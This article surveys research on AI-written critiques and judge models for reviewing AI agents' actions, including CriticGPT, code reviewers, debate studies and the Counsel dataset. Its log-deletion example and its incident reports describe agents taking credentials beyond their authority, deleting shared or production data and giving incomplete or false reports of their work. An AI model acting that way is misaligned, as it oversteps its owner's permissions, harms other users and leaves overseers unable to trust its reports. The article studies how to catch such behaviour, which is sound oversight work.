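# AI-written critiques as an aid to reviewing what AI agents do

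## What it takes to review an AI agent's actions

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools and reading what they return. Agents now write software, answer customers and administer computer systems. They produce so much work that developers have turned to other AI models to help check it. One way a model can help is by writing a critique that explains what is wrong with another model's work. Such critiques have helped people judge summaries and code. It is less clear that they help as much in reviewing a series of actions on a live system, some of which may give the agent access or control that nobody meant it to have.

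### Agents, trajectories and critiques

A tool is a program that the model can call, such as a web search, a database client or a command line. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, the model calls a tool by writing a message addressed to it. The program runs, and its response is added to the conversation as a new message. The model then writes again, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a message that ends its turn. The trajectory is the full record of the run, with messages, tool calls and tool outputs in order. A step is one message or tool call in the trajectory.

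A critique is a written explanation of what is wrong with an output or a step. A verdict is the judgement alone, given as a yes or no or as a number. A judge model is a language model that gives verdicts on another model's work, with or without critiques, and a critic is a model prompted or trained to write critiques. One model often does both jobs. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had judge models review agents' runs step by step, writing a critique of each step and then a yes-or-no verdict on whether it contained an error. A "yes" verdict is called a flag, and people can flag steps too.

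People review agents in two settings. During development they rate finished runs, either to measure how good an agent is or to pick examples for training the next one. This is slow. Pisupati and colleagues cite an estimate of about two hours to annotate one run on SWE-bench, a popular test of software repair. Their own annotators only checked steps that a judge model had already flagged, and still needed about 20 minutes for a customer-service run and 30 for a data-science run. Developers therefore leave much of the rating to judge models. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists model comparison, reward signals for reinforcement learning and the filtering of synthetic training data among the uses of these verdicts, so a judge model's blind spot can pass into the next model's training.

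In the other setting, the agent is at work, and a reviewer may rule on a proposed action before it runs (review before execution) or investigate a trajectory whose actions have already run (review after the fact). Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked its users to approve commands and file changes by default. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests, and over time people stopped paying close attention to them. Because most commands are harmless, a careful user and a careless one would give the same answer nearly every time, so the 93% alone does not prove inattention. Since August 2026, a classifier, a judge model that allows or blocks each action, has made these decisions by default. The reason, according to Vorwerck (2026) in *Running auto mode in production*, is that the person approving each command becomes the bottleneck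 once sessions stretch to hours or run in parallel. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approving every action in a long chain as impossible and recommends a mix of approval at chosen checkpoints, live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight.

### An example: deleting old logs

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to delete log files more than 30 days old from a test server, and gives it an ordinary user account. The run takes eight steps.

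| Step | What the agent does | What comes back | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the log folder | 212 files older than 30 days | |
| 2 | Tries to delete them | "Permission denied" | |
| 3 | Searches configuration files for another way in | Another team's script, with an administrator key in it | Warning sign |
| 4 | Logs in with the key | An administrator session | Power-seeking |
| 5 | Deletes the 212 files | No error | The task itself |
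| 6 | Deletes a neighbouring folder named "old" | No error | Side effect |
| 7 | Schedules a nightly clean-up with administrator rights | "Job created" | Power-seeking and side effect |
| 8 | Reports that the old logs are gone | | True, but incomplete |

A side effect is a change an agent makes to its surroundings that the task did not call for. Step 6 is a clear example. The agent assumed the folder held more logs, but two other teams kept shared test data there.

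Power-seeking means gaining access, resources or independence beyond what the task needs and its owner allowed. Step 4 is debatable, because the job did need more access than the agent had, and a colleague in a hurry might have used the same key. But the engineer never offered the key, and the agent could have stopped at step 2 and asked. Step 7 is a clearer case, because the logs were already gone and the new job goes on using administrator rights every night after the engineer thinks the work is over. Deciding where to draw the line is hard, and the SysAdmin tests, discussed later, depend on that judgement.

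The final report is accurate, but it leaves out everything the engineer would have wanted to hear about: the key, the shared folder and the nightly job. An automatic check that looked only for the 212 files would also pass the run.

Anthropic's log of internal incidents records similar steps. In one incident, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic calls the main pattern overeager behaviour and considers it tricky to catch, because the agent is trying to help and its reasoning contains nothing hostile. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) likewise distinguishes overeagerness, where a model oversteps while pursuing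 the user's goal, from sabotage, where it pursues a goal at odds with the user's. The marks in the table do not depend on motive, because the administrator job exists in either case.

### How this differs from judging a text

Reviewing an agent's actions means reading a long record. Someone checking a summary has only the summary and its source to read, but an agent may work for hours, days or even weeks, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports of the company's own systems. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that a review of every tool call may still miss the one consequential call among hundreds. In the log example, step 6 is one line out of eight, and a patient reader would probably catch it. The same reader would be less likely to catch it in the middle of a night's work. Length is also the best argument for an AI critic,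 since a critique that points to the right step saves a person most of the reading, but the critic has to find that step first.

The record of an agent's actions doesn't capture the full state of the system. When the agent deletes the folder, the tool returns no error, and the trajectory doesn't show who was using it. You et al. make the general point that a judge model can't inspect workspace files, database records or live web pages through the text it receives. This is a reason to use a judge agent, which is a judge model with its own tools for gathering evidence before it gives a verdict.

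Users can miss damage that an agent does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses reports of agents damaging files, 42% of which involve harm outside the project the agent was working on. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In the reports that cover whether users noticed the damage, most noticed at once, but 10% found out later and 8% never did. The last two figures are probably too low for agents in general, because damage that nobody notices is seldom reported.

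An agent's own report is a poor substitute for inspecting the system it acted on. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, ran agents built on small open-weight models against real database software and compared what the agents reported with what had changed. In at least a fifth of the damaging trials, the agent gave no usable description of what it had done, usually because it had used up its allotted turns before writing a report. Of the reports that agents did write, at least 4% overlooked the change or denied it. Kaya and colleagues advise operators to compare the state of the system before and after. Even a reviewer with access to the system can stop too early. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent that installed software without authorisation. A second agent with an oversight role found the package about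 18 hours later and removed it, but a forensic review then found 107 unauthorised directories and a corrupted registry that the clean-up had left behind.

An agent's actions may be irreversible, whereas a bad summary does no harm while it awaits review, and its author can rewrite it. In April 2026 a coding agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's production database and its backups. The agent did not ask for confirmation first, according to the founder's account as reported in Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026). Kaya and colleagues recount that the agent had hit a credential mismatch and found a token with too much access in an unrelated file, a sequence very close to steps 2 to 4 of the log example. The hosting provider later recovered the data from its own backups.

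Whether a mistake can be undone depends on the system as well as the agent. Kaya and colleagues tested agents on several databases, each in its standard configuration. The rate of permanent loss of protected records ranged from zero in 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, which by default saves a snapshot before a user empties or drops a table, to 15% on MySQL and SQLite. The test set-up put MySQL at a disadvantage because it left the database's change log unable to rebuild the data. Other mistakes, such as leaking a password, cannot be undone at all.

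Only review before execution helps with irreversible actions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls a question that arrives after such an action notification rather than control. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) likewise argues that reviewing outputs is unreliable and that people need to assess agents while they run. But stopping an agent can also do harm. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which tests both diagnosis after a failure and live oversight, has an AI supervisor review every irreversible action before it executes. The supervisor can let the action through or, at most once per run, replace it with another. *ReplayRCA* penalizes the supervisor both for letting a mistake pass and for interfering with an agent that was about to succeed.

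A reader can check a summary against the text it summarises, but judging an agent's action also requires knowing what the owner allowed. The command in step 4 would have been fine if the engineer had written "use the key in the deployment script if you need it". OpenAI handles this with a "scope of autonomy" that the user and model agree on, covering which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. OpenAI's list of side effects includes expanding permissions, and it forbids models to accumulate credentials or other resources as an end in itself. Real instructions are rarely this explicit. In one of Anthropic's cases, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent moved to delete branches on the shared remote server when the user may have meant only local copies. A critic that has read the whole trajectory can still be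 wrong about such a case, because only the user knows what they meant.

Steps that look harmless on their own can be harmful together. Administrators routinely read configuration files and log in with keys, and a nightly job that clears old logs is good practice. A reviewer who saw only step 7 would likely approve it, but together with steps 2 to 4 it amounts to standing administrator access that nobody granted. OpenAI reached the same conclusion from using long-running models internally, where steps that looked acceptable individually could produce an outcome nobody would have approved, and it now monitors whole trajectories as well as single actions. The agent in *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* escalated in this way from changes within one project to system-wide changes and then to attempted administrator operations, without checking at any boundary that it still had permission.

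### Three questions about critiques of agents

To establish that the benefit of critiques carries over from text to agents, researchers have to show that the critiques are correct, that people judge better with them than without them, and that this holds for rare, serious misconduct.

A good answer to one question does not answer the others. Suppose a critique of step 4 correctly states that the agent logged in with an administrator key that its owner had not given it. The engineer may still approve the run because the server is only a test server, or may have already noticed the login. In either case, the critique has changed nothing. A false critique, such as one that objects to the proper attempt at step 2, can worsen the engineer's judgement by using up attention. Answering the second question therefore requires comparing people who review similar runs with and without critiques, not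 just counting correct critiques.

Precision and recall quantify the answer to the first question. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real problems that get flagged. Suppose 10 out of 100 trajectories contain a real problem, and a reviewer flags 8 trajectories, of which 6 are among those 10. Precision is 6 out of 8, or 75%, and recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Anthropic reports two related measures for its classifier. The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that get through, which is the complement of recall, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the classifier blocks. In the example above, the equivalent figures are 4 out of 10 and 2 out of 90.

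Precision falls when problems are rarer. If the same reviewer checks 1,000 trajectories, of which 10 contain a problem, recall stays at 60%, so 6 flags are correct. The false-positive rate also stays at 2 in 90, which gives 22 false flags among the 990 harmless trajectories. Precision therefore drops from 75% to about 21% (6 of 28), and nearly four in five of the flags a person checks will be false.

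Misconduct with credentials does seem to be about this rare. Lim and Neo let three recent models continue real coding sessions in which the model's own credential failed and a colleague's was in a nearby file. The models misused the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of every 100 runs. In 24 of the 4,032 trials in the database experiments, agents used an administrator credential that the researchers had planted, mostly after the database had refused them something. However, one model used the credential in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it, far above the average.

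Rare actions are also not necessarily serious. Lim and Neo split severity into how flagrant an action was and how consequential, and the log example shows why that is useful. Using the key right after a refusal was flagrant but did little damage by itself, while deleting the shared folder was an honest mistake that did a lot of damage. A critic could be good at catching flagrant actions and poor at catching consequential ones, or the reverse.

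Measuring recall on such cases takes a lot of work, because someone has to find the problems that nobody flagged. Pisupati and colleagues kept the work manageable by having people review only trajectories with at least one flag, which, as they acknowledge, put precision before recall. If one run in 100 contains serious misconduct, finding 50 natural cases takes about 5,000 runs, or 10,000 hours of reading at two hours each. Researchers can plant temptations instead, as Lim and Neo did with the colleague's credential, but capable models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently.

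## How much critiques helped people judge summaries and code

OpenAI published the first sizeable test of AI-written critiques in June 2022, on summaries, and followed it with a study of code in June 2024. Researchers have since given critics tools and had two models debate each other before a judge. Some studies count the flaws people found, others record which critique people preferred, and only a few check whether people reached the right verdict.

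### Summaries, 2022

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models on human-written examples to write summaries and to critique them (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. In one example, the summary gave the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom was in a video game.

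The main experiment used three summaries for each question. The model wrote one, a person wrote another in good faith, and the same person wrote a third with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Six paid labelers worked on each question, two per summary, and one of the two also saw up to eight model-written critiques. All six had to write as many criticisms as they could, and those shown critiques could adopt them with a click and then edit them.

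Labelers who saw AI-written critiques found about 50% more flaws than labelers working alone. On the model's own summaries, labelers working alone found something to criticise 54% of the time and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With critiques, they found something 78% of the time and the average rating fell to 4.9.

People who see eight critiques may simply accept some bad ones, so those figures alone don't show better judgement. The deliberately flawed summaries provided a check, because their writers knew what the flaw was. Labelers found it 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The writers considered 73% of the criticisms valid when labelers worked alone and 71% when they had help. Recall rose and precision barely changed, which is good evidence that the critiques helped.

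The gain was still modest. Even with help, labelers missed more than half of the planted flaws, and most of the extra flaws they found were minor. Labelers were also told to read only as much of the passage as they needed, which probably made the critiques more useful. On the other hand, OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) points out that people need only about 10 minutes to evaluate a summary, so the task left little room for critiques to make it easier.

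Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model can detect a flaw that it doesn't put into words. They had the model write two answers to the same question and compared two ways of choosing the better one. The first used the model's own estimate of whether each answer was flawed. In the second, the model critiqued each answer, and a person judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was. On summaries, the model's estimates picked better answers than the critiques did, and the gap was about the same for larger models. On addition problems and reading-comprehension questions, the critiques did better.

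The result for summaries suggests that models can detect some problems they can't or don't explain. But a model may instead have learned that answers in a certain style tend to be flawed, in which case it has no specific flaw to describe. Either way, the reviewer learns little about what might be wrong. In the log example, a critic might give the nightly job a bad score without telling the engineer that the job keeps administrator access active.

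### Training a critic on inserted bugs, 2024

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to code that ChatGPT had written for its users. Their critic, CriticGPT, belongs to the GPT-4 family of models. It reads a question and an answer, then writes comments, each attached to a quoted piece of the code. They trained it as follows:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. In one example, a function should have made several separate lists, but the altered version made several references to a single list, so that editing one changed them all. Contractors also tried their bugs on an existing critic and aimed for bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts.
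2. Models wrote several critiques of the altered code.
3. Contractors rated the critiques. They recorded whether each one caught the inserted bug, missed anything severe, invented a problem or complained about trifles, and they ranked the critiques by overall quality.
4. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict the overall rankings.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusted the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

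The inserted bugs made the ratings more reliable. Without a known bug, contractors had to check every obscure claim and notice whatever the critique missed, and they often disagreed about which critique was better. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse. But people don't insert the same bugs that models make by themselves, and McAleese and colleagues found that the trained critic learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. A critic of agents trained on planted misconduct may likewise learn to ignore types of misconduct that nobody thought to plant.

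The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to mention the real bug, but also the more likely it was to include a false or trivial complaint. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues added a search after training. The search forces the critic to quote a piece of code and comment on it, samples four continuations, keeps the best two and repeats. After four rounds it has 28 candidate critiques, and it selects the one with the highest value of

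*r* + *λh*

where *r* is the reward model's score, *h* is the number of quoted passages and *λ* is a weight that the researchers choose. Suppose one critique scores 2.0 with two quoted passages and another scores 1.4 with five. With *λ* at 0.1 the short critique wins, by 2.2 to 1.9. With *λ* at 0.3 the long one wins, by 2.9 to 2.6. A higher *λ* therefore gives longer critiques that catch more bugs and contain more false claims. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would help human raters most, since finding out would have required a separate round of data collection for each one.

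### The contractor, the critic and the two together

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on naturally occurring bugs, which an earlier rater had already spotted in ChatGPT's answers. On inserted bugs, which were more severe and harder to find, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques more than 80% of the time. The human critiques came from contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python, who spent about 50 minutes on each and could run the code. McAleese and colleagues accept that some people could beat CriticGPT, but the people it was compared with were the contractors who produced ChatGPT's training data.

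In another condition, contractors started from the critic's draft and edited it.

| | Contractor alone | Critic alone | Contractor with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs caught | Fewest | Many more | About as many as the critic alone |
| Invented problems | Fewest | Most | In between |
| Preferred to a contractor's critique, on natural bugs | | 62.8% | 60.4% |

The contractors often kept the critic's comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. This made the critiques more accurate, but the margins of error on the two preference rates overlap, so the comparison doesn't show that raters preferred the joint critiques to the critic's own. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, which announced the critic, also acknowledges that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing a problem the model had invented.

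Every item in both test sets contained a known bug, so the critic's precision would probably be lower in ordinary use, where more of the code is correct.

McAleese and colleagues also ran two experiments that come closer to testing whether critiques improve people's verdicts. In the first, the critic reviewed ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic claimed to find a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. The comparison is suggestive, but the 24% covers only answers that the critic had picked out, so it reflects both the critic's skill at finding suspect answers and its influence on the contractor.

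The second experiment had an objective right answer. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard competition problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to decide which was which without running them. The critiques gave no significant help. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because they had sampled ChatGPT many times to get solutions to such hard problems but gave the critic only one attempt at each. They also used an early critic without the search step. Even so, this was the study's most direct test of whether critiques help people judge better.

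The study also complicates the earlier finding that models detect some flaws they don't explain. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models only to classify whether someone had altered the code. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. Critiques and bare verdicts can each catch flaws the other misses, which is a reason to collect both.

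McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that their setting was far from agent work. The code was short, the critic couldn't look at other files, and they did not study bugs that spread over many lines. OpenAI's announcement also lists long tasks and errors spread over many places as problems to solve before critics can help people supervise agents.

### A reviewer that can open the repository and run the code

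In September 2025 OpenAI released a code reviewer as part of Codex, its coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), the reviewer navigates the whole codebase, follows dependencies between files, and runs the code and its tests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT influenced the design but was unsuitable for practical deployment.

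Most earlier attempts at automated code review gave the model only the diff, the lines that a proposed change adds or removes. This is fast, but some problems can't be seen in the diff. Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, gives the example of a change that renames a notification from "completed" to "done". The program still compiles and the change looks like tidying up, but other software that listens for the old name stops receiving the notification.

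Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5, given only the diff, caught many important problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could also access the repository and execute code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Specific training for code review improved the results further. Experienced software engineers rated comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects and found the trained model's comments less likely to be wrong or unimportant. Tools thus eased the trade-off that McAleese and colleagues had faced, because a reviewer that can test a suspected problem doesn't have to either report it unchecked or drop it.

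The trade-off didn't disappear, and the team chose to give up some recall for higher precision, on the grounds that developers ignore a noisy reviewer. They judge the value of a comment by

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a bug would take an hour to fix later, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with a 70% chance of being right saves an average of 42 − 10 − 6 = 26 minutes. At a 20% chance, the average is 12 − 10 − 16 = −14 minutes, so the reviewer should not make the comment. Whether a comment is worth making also depends heavily on the stakes. If missing a problem would waste 10,000 minutes, even a comment with a 1% chance of being right saves about 70 minutes on average. A reviewer tuned for everyday bugs may therefore leave out too many comments about rare and serious ones.

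By October 2025 the deployed reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests (proposed code changes) a day. Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive. These responses show that developers find the comments useful, but they are a poor measure of precision because an author may accept a wrong comment or dismiss a correct one.

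In a talk about the system described in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz recalled that she first thought a comment on her own code was wrong and took an hour to discover it was right. Even the experienced engineers OpenAI hired found it hard to assess comments on code they didn't maintain. Trębacz also reported that people were starting to rely on the reviewer and could take a clean review as proof that code was safe. She and her colleagues have seen fewer merged changes that later needed bug fixes, but without a comparison group it's hard to say how much of this is due to the reviewer.

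The reviewer seems to do slightly worse on code written by agents. Developers revised the code after 46% of its comments on changes written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% for human-written changes. In a separate test on known issues, the reviewer found fewer in Codex's code, and its recall fell faster there when it had less compute. Codex writes and reviews code with the same underlying model, so it might also learn to write code with flaws that its own review misses. Trębacz and colleagues have seen no clear sign of this, but their test included only issues that people had already found, so it couldn't measure what both the reviewer and the people had missed.

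Access to the repository also doesn't reveal what the owner wants. In July 2026 OpenAI let teams write their own review rules in a file that the reviewer reads, such as a rule that a certain notification must keep its name. Srikanth reports that in OpenAI's tests, the reviewer found 98% of the problems it was required to find with the rules and 58.3% without them. The tests used violations of known rules, so the 98% is weak evidence of how well the reviewer finds problems that nobody wrote a rule for. Still, the large increase suggests that the reviewer had missed many problems because it didn't know what the team wanted. By then, several of the same researchers had turned from reviewing code to reviewing actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-review, a separate agent that approves or denies a coding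 agent's boundary-crossing actions.

### Debates in front of human and AI judges, 2026

A single critique goes unanswered unless the reader can rebut it. In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them, so each side has a reason to expose the other's errors. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debate in October 2026 with 507 people and a range of AI judges (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026).

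One study used 100 pairs of claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic airliners. Each pair had one true claim and one false claim. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words for each. Participants chose a claim, then chose again after reading the debate. By design, about half of them started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. For comparison, other participants talked to a single AI adviser that argued for one claim, which was false half of the time.

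The debates raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% to 48.8%). The debate group started 10 points lower, which gave it more room to improve, but it also finished about 9 points higher. The 507 participants were split across the five human experiments, so each figure comes from a fraction of them.

The AI judges in the table had no beliefs planted in them.

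| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The study's title slightly overstates these results. GPT-5.2 improved, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro also improved when Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold certain beliefs beforehand. All the larger models remained far more accurate than people. Carro and colleagues think the models probably knew many of the facts from training, which left a debate little to add. The collapse of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, is harder to explain this way and suggests that some judges are too weak to follow the arguments.

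Two other studies from 2026 support the idea that the gap between critic and judge matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes that debate helps when the critic is better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is alone, and its results are consistent with this. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* weakened an AI judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. This judge did better with each added turn of debate, whereas in early tests the normal judge gained nothing from a third turn. An AI judge can therefore benefit from argument if it lacks something the argument supplies and can still follow it.

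For critiques of agents, the single adviser's failure is the more worrying result, because it shows that people couldn't reliably tell good advice from bad when they heard only one side. The adviser isn't a fair stand-in for a critic, though, since a critic is meant to be right and the adviser had to defend whichever claim it was given.

### Which results depend on a short, visible output

The trade-off between catching more problems and raising more false alarms appeared in both short pieces of code and whole repositories, so it will probably appear with agents too. The evidence for several of the gains is narrower, because it comes from people who could see all the material they were judging. The summary labelers had both the passage and the summary, and could check a critique by finding the relevant sentence. The contractors who deleted CriticGPT's false comments could see all of the code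 and run it.

CriticGPT attaches each comment to one quoted passage. This works for a wrong line of code but poorly for the nightly job in the log example, where the objection depends on the refusal and the borrowed key several steps earlier. The debates were also about single claims that a reader could take in at once. Carro and colleagues note that the claims were difficult because they required specialist knowledge, not a long chain of reasoning, and that this limits how far the results apply to complex tasks.

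OpenAI's code reviewer depends least on a short, visible output, since it can open files that the diff leaves out. But it reviews changes still waiting for approval, and it can run the code repeatedly before anyone merges it. A reviewer can't test the deletion of a shared folder on a live server this way.

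## How people graded AI critiques of agent steps in the Counsel dataset

For Counsel, a dataset from June 2026, Pisupati and colleagues had judge models critique agents' runs one step at a time, then asked experts to grade whether each critique was correct. Most earlier datasets compared only a judge model's verdict with a person's, so a judge could score well by giving the right verdict for the wrong reason.

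### What the judges and the annotators saw

The agents worked on two kinds of task. In τ-bench retail, an agent serves a simulated customer of an online shop, using tools to look up and change orders while following the shop's rules. In DA-Code, an agent writes code to clean and analyse data. Pisupati and colleagues dropped any DA-Code task on which two stronger models succeeded less than half the time, partly because some tasks had unclear instructions. This left an easier set of tasks than the original.

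The judges were two open-weight models from 2025. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B reviewed the runs twice, once with low and once with high reasoning effort, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B reviewed them without extended reasoning. For each step, the judge received the conversation so far, a list of the agent's tools and the step itself, but not what happened next or its own comments on earlier steps. Its instructions were to flag any error, including unnecessary or inefficient steps, but to assume that an agent would do what it had just said it would do. One critique was that the agent had looked up an order under a placeholder number when the customer had already supplied the right one.

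The annotators were three data scientists, each with more than 10 years' experience. They saw the whole run, including the steps after the flag and the judge's other comments. They gave each flagged step one of three labels:

- **Spot on:** the step contains an error and the critique explains it correctly.
- **Poor reasoning but correct location:** the step contains an error, but the critique gives a wrong or inadequate explanation.
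- **Should not have flagged:** the step contains no error.

There is no label for a good explanation in the wrong place, because a critique can't correctly explain an error that doesn't exist.

Like a reviewer who rules on an action before it runs, the judges couldn't see what the agent did next, but the annotators could. In the log example, a judge might object at step 3, when the agent starts searching configuration files for another way in. An annotator who knows that the agent then used another team's key would probably agree. If the agent had instead found the key and asked the engineer for permission, an annotator might count the same objection as a false alarm. Some of the false alarms in Counsel may therefore have been reasonable when the judge raised them.

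All three annotators labelled the first 15 runs, and their agreement was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two people randomly assigning labels in the proportions found in Counsel would disagree about 63% of the time, so 0.78 corresponds to disagreement on roughly 14% of critiques. After that, one annotator labelled each run and a senior annotator made periodic checks. The annotators could always see the judge's critique, which may have made them more likely to accept it. Agreement between annotators can't rule this out, since the same critique could sway all three.

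### How often the critiques were right

The annotators graded 1,131 critiques from 225 runs.

| Judge | Critiques | Spot on | Right place, poor reasoning | False alarm | Right place overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 430 | 250 (58%) | 112 (26%) | 68 (16%) | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning | 453 | 157 (35%) | 109 (24%) | 187 (41%) | 59% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 148 (60%) | 68 (27%) | 32 (13%) | 87% |
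| All | 1,131 | 555 (49%) | 289 (26%) | 287 (25%) | 75% |

The abstract gives higher figures for the strongest judge, about 88% on location and 65% on reasoning. No judge reaches both figures across all its critiques. The closest match comes from Qwen3's critiques of customer-service runs by an agent built on the same model, where 77 of 87 had the right location and 56 were spot on. The table's percentages are calculated from the published counts for all of each judge's critiques, so they are a better guide to overall performance.

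GPT-OSS-120B did much better with more reasoning. At high effort it made slightly fewer critiques than at low effort, but it correctly located 362 errors, up from 266, and raised 68 false alarms, down from 187. It therefore avoided the trade-off that CriticGPT had faced. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with OpenAI's o3 in *TRAIL*, a set of agent runs with human-annotated errors. On web-research tasks, the share of o3's flags that fell on a step with an annotated error rose from 33% at low effort to 54% at high effort.

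Qwen3's critiques varied more in quality between tasks than GPT-OSS-120B's did. Qwen3's were spot on 63% of the time in customer service and 43% in data science, while those from GPT-OSS-120B at high effort were spot on 58% and 60% of the time. The data-science figures come from only 44 and 55 critiques, so the true difference between the judges could easily be smaller or larger. Pisupati and colleagues also checked whether judges were more lenient toward agents from their own model family and found no significant evidence that they were.

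### A right location with a wrong explanation

Judged by their verdicts alone, 844 of the critiques would count as correct, but 289 of those, about a third, had poor explanations. Poor explanations matter most when a person has to decide what to do about a flag.

Suppose a judge flags the nightly job in the log example and writes that it is unnecessary because the old logs are already gone. The flag is in the right place and the statement is true, but the critique misses the main problem, which is the job's standing administrator rights. An engineer who reads it may decide the redundant clean-up is harmless and leave the job in place. A flag with no critique might have been more useful, because the engineer might have looked at the job more closely.

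The opposite can also happen, when a person who knows the system looks at the flagged step, ignores the poor explanation and sees the real error. Counsel doesn't show how often either happens, because the annotators graded critiques and didn't have to decide whether to accept an agent's work.

Pisupati and colleagues also ran a small experiment to test whether critiques help the agent itself. A judge reviewed each output of a customer-service agent built on GPT-5-mini and could send it back once with a critique. In some versions, the judge's prompt included 20 example critiques from Counsel. Over 10 rounds of all 115 tasks, the agent did significantly better only when annotators had labelled all 20 examples "spot on". Mixed or poor examples made no significant difference, and neither did giving examples directly to the agent. The gain was small and the examples came from the same kind of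 task, but the result is some evidence that the quality of the explanation matters. A more ambitious use of such labels would be to train a critic on them.

### Errors that nobody flagged

Annotators graded only the steps that judges had flagged, so the dataset measures precision but not recall. GPT-OSS-120B located 362 errors at high effort, which could be 72% of 500 real errors or 36% of 1,000.

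The judges can still be compared because they all reviewed the same runs. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS-120B at high effort had similar location precision, at 87% and 84%, but GPT-OSS-120B located 68% more errors. Qwen3 looks slightly better on precision alone, but it missed at least 146 more errors than GPT-OSS-120B.

Measuring recall requires people to label whole runs, including the ones that no judge flagged. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for more than 1,400 runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* and tested six recent models as judges. On software repair, GPT-5.5 recognised 82% of the failed runs and Claude Opus 4.6 only 32%. Their precision was similar, at 61% and 66% respectively, so a dataset built like Counsel would have made these two judges look much alike.

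The errors in Counsel are also mostly ordinary ones, such as wrong arguments, misread rules and wasted steps. A judge that explains these well may still miss an agent taking access it shouldn't have.

### Why 20 minutes and two hours are not comparable

Counsel's annotators spent 20 to 30 minutes on a run, while TRAIL estimates two hours for a software-repair run. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that AI critiques cut the time by at least three-quarters.

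The two-hour figure covers both annotating a run in detail and checking the annotations. TRAIL's annotators went through every step of 148 runs and found 841 errors, recording each one's location, type, supporting evidence and seriousness. They also scored each run for reliability, security, planning and how well it followed instructions. Deshpande and colleagues report that this took 30 minutes for a web-research run and 40 for a software-repair run. Four rounds of checking, at 20 minutes each, brought the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes.

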